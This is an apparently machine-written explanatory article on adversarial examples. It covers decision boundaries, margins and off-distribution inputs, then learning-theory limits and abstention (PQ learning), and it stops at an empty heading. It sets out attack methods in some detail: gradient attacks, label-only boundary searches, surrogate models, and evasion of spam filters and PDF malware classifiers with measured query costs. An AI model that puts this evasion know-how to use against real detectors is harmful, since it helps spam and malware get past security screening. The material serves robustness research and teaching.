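# Adversarial examples and decision boundaries: why an attacker can choose inputs from outside the training distribution

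## Classifiers, decision boundaries and the training distribution

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as emails into spam and legitimate mail, or photographs into cats, dogs and trucks. Developers usually train a classifier on labelled examples and then measure its accuracy on further examples from the same source. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker chooses to make the classifier err, usually by changing a natural input too slightly for a person to notice. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) dates early attacks of this kind to work from 1988 and to demonstrations against spam filters in 2004. It credits two groups with independently finding, in 2013, an effective way to construct such inputs for neural networks. A classifier can do well on tests and badly under attack largely because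 a test score measures accuracy on inputs from the same source as the training examples, while an attacker can choose inputs from outside that source.

A classifier's input is a list of numbers. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, is a list of 3,072 numbers, or a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. The classifier computes a score for each class from these numbers and labels the input with the highest-scoring class. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the two highest scores are equal, and crossing it changes the label. Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, define the margin of an input as the size of the smallest change that moves it onto the boundary. Any change smaller than the margin therefore leaves the label the same.

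Two norms are commonly used to measure the size of a change to an input. The l2 norm is the change's straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the coordinates. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. In experiments on 32-by-32 colour images, with each colour value between 0 and 1, a usual limit is 8/255 in the l-infinity norm. Changing all 3,072 coordinates by 8/255 gives an l2 norm of about 1.74, compared with about 0.03 for changing only one coordinate by that amount. Both changes have the same l-infinity norm, but *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) points out that a human observer would not judge them equal.

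The choice of norm also affects which boundary is best. In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) compare two boundaries between classes that lie on concentric spheres. The first keeps the greatest l-infinity distance from both classes, and the second keeps the greatest l2 distance. They prove that the ratio of the first boundary's l2 margin to the second's shrinks in proportion to 1/√d as the number of dimensions d grows. A classifier can therefore be hard to attack under one norm and easy to attack under the other. Unless otherwise specified, "margin" means the l2 margin.

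The training distribution, written P, is the probability distribution from which training inputs and ordinary test inputs come. Nobody can write down P for photographs; developers only have samples from it. A high-probability region is a set of inputs that holds almost all the probability of P, and an off-distribution input lies outside such a region, so P would almost never produce it. The region can be tiny compared with the space around it. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) uses a formal version of this idea, in which a distribution is localized if some set holds at least 1 − b of its probability and has a volume of at most C·e^(−an), where n is the number of dimensions and a, b and C are constants. Each added dimension reduces the permitted volume by the same factor.

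Natural images are confined to a small part of the input space, since 3,072 pixel values picked at random produce static. Researchers usually assume that natural data lie on or near a surface, called the data manifold, that has far fewer dimensions than the input space. The codimension is the number of dimensions of the input space minus that of the manifold. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) estimate that the images of a single class have about 20 dimensions, both in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images with a 3,072-dimensional input space, and in ImageNet, whose larger images have a 150,528-dimensional one. The codimension is then about 3,050 for CIFAR-10 and 150,500 for ImageNet. Their method tends to underestimate the dimension when samples are limited, so 20 is better read as a lower bound, but even 200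 dimensions would leave CIFAR-10 with a codimension above 2,800.

When the data manifold has high codimension, many directions lead off it. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell consider a tube of small radius around the manifold. The tube has the full dimension of the input space, however few dimensions the manifold has, and a classifier can be correct at every point on the manifold but wrong in much of the tube.

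### Close, improbable, off the manifold

In discussions of adversarial examples, people often conflate being close to a natural input, having low probability under P, and lying off the data manifold. Closeness is the distance between two inputs. Probability depends on how often P produces inputs of that kind, and whether an input is off the manifold depends on its position relative to the manifold.

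An input can be outside the training distribution, off the manifold of natural images, or far from the training examples without being all three. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), a textbook treatment, counts photographs of a dog breed missing from the training set as out of distribution. Such a photograph is still a natural image, so it lies on any reasonable manifold of natural images, though it may be far from every training image when compared pixel by pixel. The same text grades out-of-distribution inputs as near or far by their distance from the training data, which makes sense only if distance from the data and membership in the distribution are separate. Sensor noise, meanwhile, pushes nearly every real photograph slightly off any smooth surface without making it unusual.

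An input can also have all three properties at once. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, give a simple example from EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters in which certain background pixels always have the same value. Changing one of those pixels slightly produces an image that is very close to a real one, yet has probability zero under the data distribution and lies off the manifold, because every image on the manifold has the constant value there. This is possible because the region that holds the data is extremely thin in most directions, so a small change can move an image outside it.

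### Average inputs and chosen inputs

The error set of a classifier is the set of all inputs that it labels wrongly. Test error estimates the probability that an input drawn from P is in the error set. It does not show where the error set lies or how hard it is to find an input in it.

Suppose the error set has a probability of one in a billion. A test on 10,000 fresh inputs then has a one in 100,000 chance of finding an error, and a 95% chance of finding one would require about three billion inputs. The classifier is excellent for anyone whose inputs arrive at random. But an attacker who knows one member of the error set can cause an error every time by submitting it repeatedly.

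Wu and Hilton (2024) explain in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that when a failure has a probability far below 1/n, n random samples almost always contain none, so they can't be used to distinguish a probability of 10^-10 from one of 10^-20. They studied how often random text would make small language models produce one particular next token (a word or piece of a word). They picked tokens with frequencies between 10^-9 and 10^-5, which they established by running about 4.3 billion random inputs for each model and type of text. The estimation methods got only 65,536 runs. At a frequency of 10^-9, that many random draws would show the event in roughly one attempt out of 15,000. Methods that drew inputs from a different distribution, weighted towards those likely to trigger the token, and then corrected for the weighting did much better than random sampling.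 *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) reports a similar gap for a driving agent. In the median case, random testing needed an expected 2.7 hours to find a failure, while a search that chose which situations to try needed 1.1 minutes.

In both of those studies the failures were inputs that the ordinary distribution could produce, only seldom. An attacker who may alter inputs has more room still. One of the networks in the work of Salvatore and colleagues labels 94.78% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Its robust accuracy, the share of test images that it still labels correctly under the strongest available attack within a stated norm limit, is 0% at the limit of 8/255. (A measured robust accuracy is always an upper bound, because a better attack may exist.)

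Errors can be rare and still lie close to ordinary inputs. Szegedy and colleagues, whose 2013 paper introduced the term "adversarial example", suggested that this might be because the errors have extremely low probability yet are dense, as the rational numbers are among the real numbers. Tanay and Griffin make the analogy explicit with a classifier that labels an irrational number by its sign and a rational number by the opposite of its sign. A real number drawn at random is irrational with probability one, so the classifier never fails a test, although there are errors arbitrarily close to every number. This proves that such a classifier is possible, but Tanay and Griffin object that it gives no reason to expect a trained network to behave so strangely. They show that adversarial examples can occur even when the boundary is perfectly flat.

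### Two classifiers that no test can tell apart

In a simple example, each input has two coordinates, x and y. All training and test inputs lie at two points on the line y = 0, with one class at x = −1 and the other at x = 1. One classifier is sign(x), which gives the label +1 where x is positive and −1 where it is negative. Another is sign(x + 10y). Both classifiers label every training and test input correctly, because the term 10y is zero when y = 0.

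Their boundaries are very different. The boundary of sign(x) is the vertical line x = 0, and the point (1, 0) has margin 1. The boundary of sign(x + 10y) is the line x + 10y = 0. For a straight boundary the margin is the absolute value of the score divided by the length of the weight vector, here (1, 10), whose length is √101. The score at (1, 0) is 1, so the margin is 1/√101, or about 0.1. To find the nearest boundary point, move from (1, 0) against the weight vector by that distance:

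(1 − 1/101, −10/101) ≈ (0.99, −0.099).

Slightly further, at (0.99, −0.1), the score is −0.01 and the label flips. Nearly all of the move is in the y direction, in which the data do not vary. If the line y = 0 represents the data manifold, the point (0.99, −0.1) is close to a natural input but has probability zero and lies off the manifold. The origin also has probability zero, but it lies on the line and is one unit from either class.

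The number 10 is arbitrary. For sign(x + ky) the margin of (1, 0) is 1/√(1 + k²), so k = 1,000 brings the boundary within 0.001 of the data without reducing accuracy. Tanay and Griffin prove more generally that tilting a flat boundary along a direction in which the data have no variance multiplies every data point's distance to the boundary by the same positive factor and changes no labels. The result nearly holds when the data have a little variance in that direction. In their example, the data have variance 1 in one direction and one millionth in the other, and tilting the boundary from 9 degrees to 81 degrees changes the label of only 0.2% of the data.

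A method that looks for the largest margin would choose sign(x) here. One that only counts training errors has no reason to prefer it.

The two-dimensional example is misleading in one respect, because random noise crosses the tilted boundary almost as readily as an attacker does. A step of length 0.2 from (1, 0) in a random direction crosses it about one time in three. In 3,072 dimensions, typically only about 1/55 of a random step's length lies along any given direction, so noise must be about 55 times as long as the margin to cross a flat boundary regularly. This fits the inference by Mickisch and colleagues that neural networks, which tolerate random noise fairly well, have a boundary that is close in a few directions and further away in most.

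### When an input counts as adversarial

The training data don't determine whether the tilted classifier is wrong at (0.99, −0.1), because no labelled example lies off the line. The classifier is wrong there if the true class depends on x alone, but if the true rule is sign(x + 10y), it is right and sign(x) is wrong.

A change of label is therefore not necessarily a mistake. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) illustrates this with a bank's automated loan decisions. If an applicant's salary rises by €5,000 and they pay off a loan, the system may correctly change a refusal to an approval. If they get the same approval by inventing two pets on the form, they have fooled the system. The same optimization can find either change, so telling them apart requires comparing the system's decision with the correct one.

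Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sort the definitions in the literature by what they compare the classifier's label for the changed input with. Let x be the original input, x′ the changed input, h the classifier's label and c the true label. To compare the definitions, suppose x is a handwritten 3 that the classifier reads correctly, and a small change turns it into x′, which people read as a 5.

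| Definition | Condition | Classifier reads x′ as 3 | Classifier reads x′ as 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | h(x′) ≠ h(x) | not adversarial | adversarial |
| Error region | h(x′) ≠ c(x′) | adversarial | not adversarial |
| Corrupted instance | h(x′) ≠ c(x) | not adversarial | adversarial |

All three definitions agree when the classifier is right about x (h(x) = c(x)) and the change doesn't alter the true label (c(x) = c(x′)). Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues argue that both conditions nearly always hold for accurate classifiers and small changes. But *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) describes exceptions like the altered 3, where a change within a norm limit alters what people see but not the model's answer. The model agreed with human labellers on 60% of the images that an automated method made in this way. On images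 that people made by hand, it agreed 12% of the time, which is no better than chance. The prediction-change definition doesn't count it as an error when the model keeps its old answer on such images.

The numbers can also differ widely. Diochnos and colleagues study rules on strings of random bits that answer yes only if every bit on a certain list is 1. Suppose the true rule lists 4 bits and the learned rule lists 100. By their formulas, an attacker must flip 50 bits on average to change the learned rule's answer, but at most 5 on average to make that answer wrong. Setting the 4 bits of the true rule to 1 makes the correct answer yes, while the learned rule almost certainly still answers no. Diochnos and colleagues therefore prefer the error-region definition, under which a perfect classifier has no adversarial examples.

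Experimenters mostly cannot use a definition that requires c(x′), the true label of the changed input. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) notes that changed inputs usually come without labels, and adopts the corrupted-instance definition, which compares the classifier's output on the changed input with the original input's true label. Salvatore and colleagues define robust accuracy using the same comparison. The reliability of such figures depends on the assumption that the change was too small to alter the true label.

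### What the attacker can see

All three definitions concern only whether a suitable x′ exists. How an attacker can find one depends on their access to the classifier. An attacker with white-box access knows the classifier's parameters and can compute every score and how it changes with each coordinate of the input. NIST uses the term more broadly, for full knowledge of the system including its training data, and says the main reason to study such a strong attacker is to test the system against the worst case. An attacker with label-only access, which NIST calls decision-based, can submit inputs and read the returned labels. Some services also return confidence scores, which gives the attacker an intermediate level of access.

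An attacker who sees only a classifier's labels can still learn a great deal about it. For the rules on bit strings, Diochnos and colleagues observe that an attacker can submit each string that has a single zero and ones everywhere else. The answer is no exactly when the zero falls on a listed bit, so the attacker learns the entire rule with one query per bit. A neural network has far too many parameters to recover this way, but its label also changes exactly at the decision boundary, so an attacker can still search for the boundary using labels alone.

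## How an attacker finds the boundary

An attacker who knows all the parameters of a linear classifier can calculate the nearest boundary point exactly. For a neural network, they have to approximate that point in steps. An attacker who sees only labels has to find it by trial and error.

### The exact distance for a linear classifier

A linear classifier with two classes multiplies each coordinate of an input x by a weight, then adds the products and a constant b. The sign of this score, w·x + b, determines the label, so the boundary is the set of inputs with a score of zero.

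Suppose that adding a change r to x leads exactly onto the boundary. Then w·(x + r) + b = 0, and so w·r = −(w·x + b). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the absolute value of w·r is at most ||w|| ||r||, where the bars stand for the l2 norm. It follows that

||r|| ≥ |w·x + b| / ||w||.

The two sides are equal only if r points along w or directly against it. The margin is therefore |w·x + b| / ||w||, and the nearest boundary point is

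x − (w·x + b) w / ||w||².

This formula gave the margin of about 0.1 for the tilted classifier sign(x + 10y). With more than two classes, the attacker applies it to the difference between the current class's score and each other class's score, then takes the smallest distance.

For the l-infinity norm, the smallest change that reaches a linear boundary moves every coordinate by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its weight. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used this to explain how changes too small to notice can flip a label. If each of n coordinates moves by ε and the average absolute weight is m, the score changes by εmn. At the usual limit of 8/255 on a 3,072-dimensional image, that is about 96m. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and for weights of equal size they typically have only about 1/55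 of that effect.

Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Moving each pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, raised the error rate to 99%. People can still read digits altered that much. But the argument doesn't prove that every linear classifier with many inputs is this fragile. A change of εmn in the score flips the label only if it exceeds the original score, which may also grow with n.

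### Following the slope of a neural network

A neural network's score is not a linear function of its input, but an attacker with white-box access can compute the score's gradient, the rate at which it changes with each coordinate. Near the input, the score is approximately linear, with the gradient as its weights. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues moves every coordinate by ε in the direction that increases the network's loss, which measures how badly the scores fit the correct label. With ε = 0.1, this single step made one network misclassify 87% of CIFAR-10 test images.

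Goodfellow and colleagues took such results as evidence that networks are vulnerable because they behave too linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this explanation on networks that are linear within each of many regions of input space. It found that an image and its adversarial version lay in different regions, whereas they would share one if the explanation were literally true. The networks' output was also less linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions. The attack still works because the gradient only has to be a useful guide to which way the scores will move. However, a single step based on the gradient can go far past the nearest boundary point.

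DeepFool (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) corrects for curvature by repeating the linear calculation. At each step, it replaces the network with its linear approximation at the current point and moves to the nearest point on that approximation's boundary, stopping when the label changes. For example, the score x² + y² − 1 has a circle of radius 1 as its boundary. At the starting point (2, 0), one unit outside the circle, the score is 3 and the gradient is (4, 0), so the linear formula gives a step of 3/4, to (1.25, 0). The next two steps lead to (1.025, 0) and (1.0003, 0). DeepFool then lengthens the total change by 2% to make sure the point crosses the boundary.

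Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that DeepFool usually crossed an image classifier's decision boundary in fewer than three steps, with changes about a fifth as long as those of the fast gradient sign method. But each step is optimal only for the current approximation of the classifier, so the path may not end at the nearest boundary point. The distance to the crossing point is therefore an upper bound on the margin.

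Projected gradient descent starts from a fixed limit and searches for an error within it. The set of inputs within the limit is called a norm ball. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the step as

x_new = Π(x + α · sign(∇L)),

where L is the loss, ∇L its gradient, α the step size and Π the projection back into the ball. For the l-infinity norm, projection means that any coordinate that has moved too far from its original value goes back to the limit. The attacker repeats the step, often from several random starting points.

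Mądry and colleagues ran the search from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The end points were far apart, but their losses were tightly clustered, without extreme outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. However, all 100,000 runs around an image could still have missed an isolated error.

### Descent with and without a density term

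None of these methods takes account of the training distribution. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, compared attacks that ignore it with attacks that try to stay close to it. Their classifier computes a score g(x) and labels an input malicious if the score is positive and legitimate if it is negative. The attacker starts with a malicious input and may change it by at most a distance d_max. A defender could block inputs that barely cross the boundary by shifting the threshold slightly, so the attacker tries to make g as low as possible.

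The basic attack is gradient descent on g. The attacker computes the gradient, takes a small step downhill, and projects the input back if the change exceeds d_max. This can fail if it leads into a region where P has almost no probability. Training fits g to the examples, so where there are none, g can take almost any value and is often nearly flat. Descent then stalls, and if g is still positive at that point, the classifier labels the input malicious.

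Whether an attacker can evade a classifier by moving away from known malicious examples depends on how the classifier labels regions without training examples. If the boundary forms a closed curve around the malicious examples, the classifier labels everything outside it legitimate, so the attacker can succeed by moving away in any direction. If the curve encloses the legitimate examples instead, the classifier labels everything outside it malicious, and moving away from known malicious examples may not bring the attacker near the legitimate ones.

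To steer the search towards legitimate data, Biggio and colleagues subtract a second term from the score:

F(x) = g(x) − (λ/n) Σ k((x − xᵢ)/h).

The sum runs over n legitimate samples xᵢ that the attacker has collected. Each adds a bump k of width h, which is high near the sample and fades with distance, so the sum roughly estimates the density of legitimate inputs at x. The number λ sets the weight given to density. When λ is 0, the attacker only wants a low score, but when it is large, they accept a less direct path to a low score to keep the input similar to legitimate ones.

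Biggio and colleagues trained a linear classifier on 100 images of handwritten 3s and 7s, then altered a 3 until the classifier labeled it a 7. With λ = 0, the score fell quickly, and the classifier reliably classified an image that barely resembled a 7 as one. With λ = 10, the score fell more slowly, and the final image looked like a mixture of the two digits.

Their more realistic test used 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDF files, which the classifiers told apart by counting how often each of about 100 keywords appeared in a file's internal structure. Removing content can break a PDF, so the attacker could only add keywords, up to 50. The classifiers' thresholds were set so that they would wrongly flag 0.5% of harmless files.

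Without the density term, adding five to ten keywords was almost always enough to evade a linear classifier. The gradient of a linear score is the same everywhere, so the attack kept adding the keyword with the most favourable weight until it reached that keyword's maximum count of 100 or ran out of allowed changes. Adding the density term made this attack less successful, because some of those changes went toward making the file resemble legitimate ones. But the density term was critical for evading neural networks. Their scores were so flat away from the boundary that descent without the term could not start on many malicious files. The density term also helped against some support vector machines with a curved boundary.

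An attacker can use inputs unlike the training data if the classifier accepts them. If it doesn't, the attacker can imitate legitimate data, which is harder. Biggio and colleagues suggest defending against the easier attack by enclosing the legitimate class in a tight boundary, though they expect this to reject more legitimate inputs by mistake.

If gradient descent stalls, that shows only that the slope of the classifier's score was no help in finding the boundary. In *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, Han and Rubinstein (2017) trained two support vector machines on the same two-dimensional data. Both models computed their scores by adding up bumps centred on training examples, and both reached 100% test accuracy. One model had narrower bumps, which left wide areas where its score hardly changed. Starting from the same two inputs, gradient descent crossed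 the boundary of the model with wider bumps, but on the model with narrower bumps it moved away from the boundary or needed far more steps.

The difference comes from the shape of the bumps, each of which has height exp(−γd²) at distance d from its centre. At d = 0.1, the height is about 0.37 for γ = 100, the wider setting, and about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ for γ = 10,000. Han and Rubinstein recommend narrower bumps to protect against gradient descent, but the boundary still exists, and an attacker can search for it without gradients.

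### Reverse-engineering a classifier from its labels

*Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) showed how an attacker can find the boundary of a linear classifier using labels alone. The attacker starts with one input of each class and changes the coordinates of one to match the other, one at a time, until the label flips. This search takes at most one query per coordinate, and the coordinate that flipped the label must have a non-zero weight. The attacker then adjusts that coordinate to reach a point right next to the boundary and steps back from the boundary by one unit. From there, they measure how far each other coordinate has to move to flip the label again, which is a shorter distance for coordinates with larger weights.

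On the tilted classifier sign(x + 10y), the attacker starts with (1, 0) and (−1, 0), which get different labels. The attacker searches between them along x and finds the boundary at x = 0. The attacker then returns to (−1, 0) and increases y until the label flips at y = 0.1, which shows that y has ten times the weight of x. No test on ordinary data could show this, and the attacker learned it by submitting inputs that P never produces.

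In Lowd and Meek's formal model of the attacker's task, "there is no assumed distribution governing the instances", so the attacker can choose inputs from outside the training distribution. They prove that for linear classifiers with continuous inputs, the number of queries needed to find an evading input whose cost is as close as desired to the minimum grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. When the attacker's cost is a weighted sum of the changes to the coordinates, the attacker needs to change only the coordinate with the most classifier weight per unit of cost.

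Yes-or-no inputs, such as whether a word appears in an email, are harder. Deciding whether a given word can ever affect the label is NP-complete, so no efficient general method is known. The attacker can still evade the filter with at most twice the minimum number of changes to their spam. They start from a legitimate message and make it more like the spam they want to send. At each step, they undo one difference between the two messages or replace two differences with one, keeping the edit only if the filter still accepts the result.

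Lowd and Meek tested this against two spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The attacker could add or remove words from a list of 1,000 common English words. The median attack changed 34 words and took about 25,000 queries against the first filter, and changed 12 words and took about 10,000 queries against the second. More than half of the attacks came within 17% of the minimum number of word changes. But in 16% of runs against the first filter and 28% against the second, the attacker never found a first word that flipped the label.

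### Walking along the boundary of a neural network

Against a neural network, the attacker can start with a binary search, which works on any boundary. They take two inputs with different labels, submit the point halfway between them, and keep whichever half still has different labels at its ends. Each query halves the gap, so ten queries divide it by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which is enough to narrow a gap of 10 to below 0.01 in any number of dimensions. The search finds a boundary point on the line between the two inputs, but the nearest boundary point may be in a completely different direction.

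The Boundary Attack, introduced in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017), approaches the original image by trial and error. It starts from an image of random pixel values, far outside the training distribution, that the network labels differently from the original. In each round, the attack takes a random sideways step that keeps the same distance from the original, then a small step towards it, and keeps the result only if the label is still wrong. It adjusts the size of the sideways steps so that about half of them succeed, which is the rate expected if the boundary is flat.

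On ImageNet networks, the Boundary Attack ended about as close to the original images as the best white-box attacks of the time, but it needed far more computation. For one network it averaged 1.2 million queries before it stopped improving, whereas the white-box attack DeepFool took about 7 evaluations of the network and 37 of its gradient. The Boundary Attack's changes became too small to see after many fewer than 1.2 million queries.

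The Boundary Attack uses no gradients, so it also works where gradients are misleading. Defensive distillation, a training method once proposed as a defence, pushes a network's output scores so close to 0 and 1 that their gradients vanish. It cut the success of gradient attacks from nearly 100% to 0.5%. But when Brendel and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack on a distilled CIFAR-10 network, the changes it found were only about 1.5 times as long as on the ordinary network. Distillation had mostly made the boundary harder to find with gradients, without moving it far.

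The Boundary Attack throws away every failed step. HopSkipJumpAttack, by Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, uses failures as well as successes to estimate which way the boundary faces. Each round has four steps:

1. Run a binary search between the current misclassified image and the original, to get very close to the boundary.
2. Add many tiny random changes to that point and submit the results. Average the changes, counting those that keep the wrong label as positive and the others as negative.
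3. Move in the averaged direction, further into the misclassified region, halving the step until the label there is wrong.
4. Run another binary search towards the original, which usually ends at a closer boundary point, and repeat.

The averaging works because the parts of the random changes that run along the boundary tend to cancel, while the parts that point across it add up. The estimate is crude. For a flat boundary in 3,072 dimensions, 100 probes give a direction whose cosine with the correct one is about 0.14, where 1 would be a perfect match. A single random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.02. Getting within 45 degrees would take about 4,800 probes. Rough estimates are enough because the attack corrects its direction in every round.

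The probes are informative only near the boundary, because farther away they all return the same label. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) identifies this narrow region as a main difficulty of label-only attacks. Chen and colleagues therefore return to the boundary in every round. They prove that an idealized version of their method, with exact gradients and a smooth boundary, converges to a point where the line to the original input meets the boundary at a right angle. Such a point can be a local minimum of the distance to that input without being the nearest boundary point.

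The table gives the median l2 distance between the original and altered images, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Getting the model to give some wrong label is much easier than getting it to give a particular one.

| Network and goal | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, any wrong label | Boundary Attack | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10, any wrong label | HopSkipJump | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
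| ImageNet, any wrong label | Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| ImageNet, any wrong label | HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet, chosen label | Boundary Attack | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
| ImageNet, chosen label | HopSkipJump | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

### Query costs in 2025 and 2026

Many recent label-only attacks under the l-infinity norm change every pixel by the same amount and search only over whether each one goes up or down, rather than estimating a precise direction. A typical method flips the signs of the changes in a large block of pixels, keeps the flip if the boundary is now closer, and repeats this with progressively smaller blocks. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that this kind of search approximates the fast gradient sign method. The search doesn't have to recover every sign. The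 paper cites earlier experiments in which the correct signs for the 20–30% of pixels with the largest gradients were enough for success rates above 70%.

The starting direction of the search matters a great deal when an attacker can make only a few queries. Liu and colleagues note that random starting directions are hard to improve with fewer than 100 queries. They choose a starting direction from the image's frequency patterns, which requires no queries, and report higher success rates than earlier attacks, especially when few queries are allowed. Blacklight, a defence designed to detect series of similar queries, detected none of their attacks.

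Reaching a chosen label is harder than reaching any wrong label. In *GuidedRay*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured how often an attacker finds a direction that reaches the target class at some distance. They took 5,000 correctly classified images from each dataset, picked a random target class for each image, and moved each pixel up or down according to whether a second image was brighter or darker at that point. On ImageNet, this reached the target class in only 0.5% of cases when the second image came from another class, and in 10% when it came from the target class. On CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes instead of 1,000, the figures were 21% and 39%.

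Their attack therefore generates varied directions from images of the target class and tests each with one query before refining any of them. It had the highest success rate of the six attacks they compared at budgets of 500, 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 queries. These budgets are a small fraction of the 1.2 million queries the Boundary Attack used, but the figures are only loosely comparable. The Boundary Attack's queries were counted until it stopped improving, whereas the newer attacks stop once they are within a set limit.

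### Surrogate models

An attacker can also search without querying the target. They train their own classifier, called a surrogate, on similar data, attack it with white-box methods, and submit the result to the target. This works because models often make the same mistakes, even when their designs or training examples differ.

The surrogate can work even when it is trained on much less data than the target. In the PDF experiments, Biggio and colleagues trained surrogates on 100 files, a fifth as many as the target was trained on, and evaded the target almost as often as with full knowledge of it. They labelled those files by querying the target, but the files' true labels worked about as well, so the attacker didn't need to query the target before the attack.

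Surrogates are less effective against networks trained to resist attack. Mądry and colleagues' most robust CIFAR-10 network classified 46% of images correctly under their strongest white-box attacks and 64% under attacks generated on other models. Liu and colleagues report that surrogates are also much less useful when their design or training data differ greatly from the target's. An attacker can combine a surrogate with a label-only search of the target. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) does this by using the surrogate's gradients to guide the search.

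A copy of the classifier is most useful to an attacker who has no particular input to disguise. Sethi and Kantardzic (2017), in *Data Driven Exploratory Attacks on Black Box Classifiers in Adversarial Domains*, note that most research assumes an attacker who wants to change one malicious input as little as possible and gives up if the change gets too large. Their attacker knows only the number, type and range of the classifier's inputs, learns a copy from accept-or-reject answers, and then submits anything the copy accepts. They carried out such attacks on classifiers for ten datasets and on Google's cloud prediction service. Because this attacker doesn't need to stay close to a natural input, they can use any accepted region, however far it is from the training data.

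## What learning theory guarantees when an attacker picks the inputs

Learning theory guarantees a trained classifier's accuracy only on inputs from the training distribution, P. The guarantee assumes that a true rule f labels every input correctly and belongs to a known class of functions. The learner receives n correctly labelled examples from P and picks any function h in the class that fits them all. Kalai and Kanade (2021) explain in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* that, with high probability, h then mislabels at most roughly d/n of fresh inputs from P, ignoring logarithmic factors, where d is the VC dimension of the class.

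The number d is the VC dimension of the class, a measure of its flexibility. A class shatters a set of points if, for every way of assigning one of two labels to each point, some function in the class produces those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set the class shatters. For example, each interval on a line defines a function that labels the points inside it positive and all others negative. The class of these functions can shatter two points, but no interval contains the outer two of three points without the middle one, so its VC dimension is 2. Linear classifiers with p inputs and a constant term have VC dimension p + 1.

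The proof is short when the class contains a finite number M of functions. Call a function bad if it errs on more than a share ε of inputs from P. A bad function fits one random example with probability at most 1 − ε, and all n examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−εn). The chance that at least one bad function in the class fits all the examples is therefore at most M·e^(−εn), which is tiny once n is well above (ln M)/ε. For infinite classes, a similar bound uses the VC dimension in place of ln M.

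When test inputs come from another distribution, Q, the guarantee still covers h's accuracy on P but not its accuracy on Q. A function can be right on every input from P and wrong on every input from Q, and no number of training examples from P will reveal the errors. For example, sign(x) and sign(x + 10y) both fit any sample from the line y = 0, however large. A weaker guarantee holds if no input is more than k times as likely under Q as under P. The error rate can then grow by a factor of at most k, but an attacker has no reason to choose inputs that meet this condition.

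### Why a classifier has to abstain

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons why no learner can guarantee few errors on arbitrary test inputs. First, the training data may not determine the labels of inputs far from them. For instance, a system that learned to read lung scans before 2019 had no examples of COVID-19. Second, an attacker can repeat any single error they find, however rare it is under P. Both problems remain even if f belongs to a known class with a small VC dimension.

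Abstention deals with the first problem but isn't enough for the second. If the classifier fixes in advance which inputs it will label, the attacker only has to find one error among them and repeat it. Goldwasser and colleagues also give the learner the whole batch of unlabelled test inputs before it decides which ones to reject, so repeated inputs show up as a suspicious cluster. This suits a detector of offensive images that can review each day's uploads together, but not a service that must give a final answer to each query immediately.

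Their example is learning an interval on a line. If some training examples are positive, the only uncertain regions are the two gaps between the outermost positive examples and the nearest negative ones. The learner makes no errors if it rejects every test input in those gaps. If every training example is negative, the true interval could lie in any gap between neighbouring examples. The learner can then reject the test inputs in each gap that holds more than k of them and label everything else negative. Since the true interval fits inside a single gap, this causes at most k errors.

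### PQ learning

Goldwasser and colleagues call their formal goal PQ learning. The learner receives n labelled examples from P and n unlabelled inputs from Q, and outputs a classifier h and a set S of inputs that it is willing to label. For every P, every Q and every f in the class, the following must hold with probability at least 1 − δ:

(probability that an input from P is outside S) + (probability that an input from Q is in S and h mislabels it) ≤ ε.

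The number of examples and the running time may grow only polynomially.

The guarantee limits rejections on P, even though the classifier will face Q, because no useful limit on rejections from Q is possible in general. Q might produce only inputs whose labels the training data don't determine, and the learner should then reject all of them. A limit on P still rules out the trivial solution of rejecting everything. It also implies that the rejection rate on Q is at most the rate on P plus the total variation distance between P and Q, a measure of how much the distributions differ that is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they don't overlap.

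### The Rejectron algorithm

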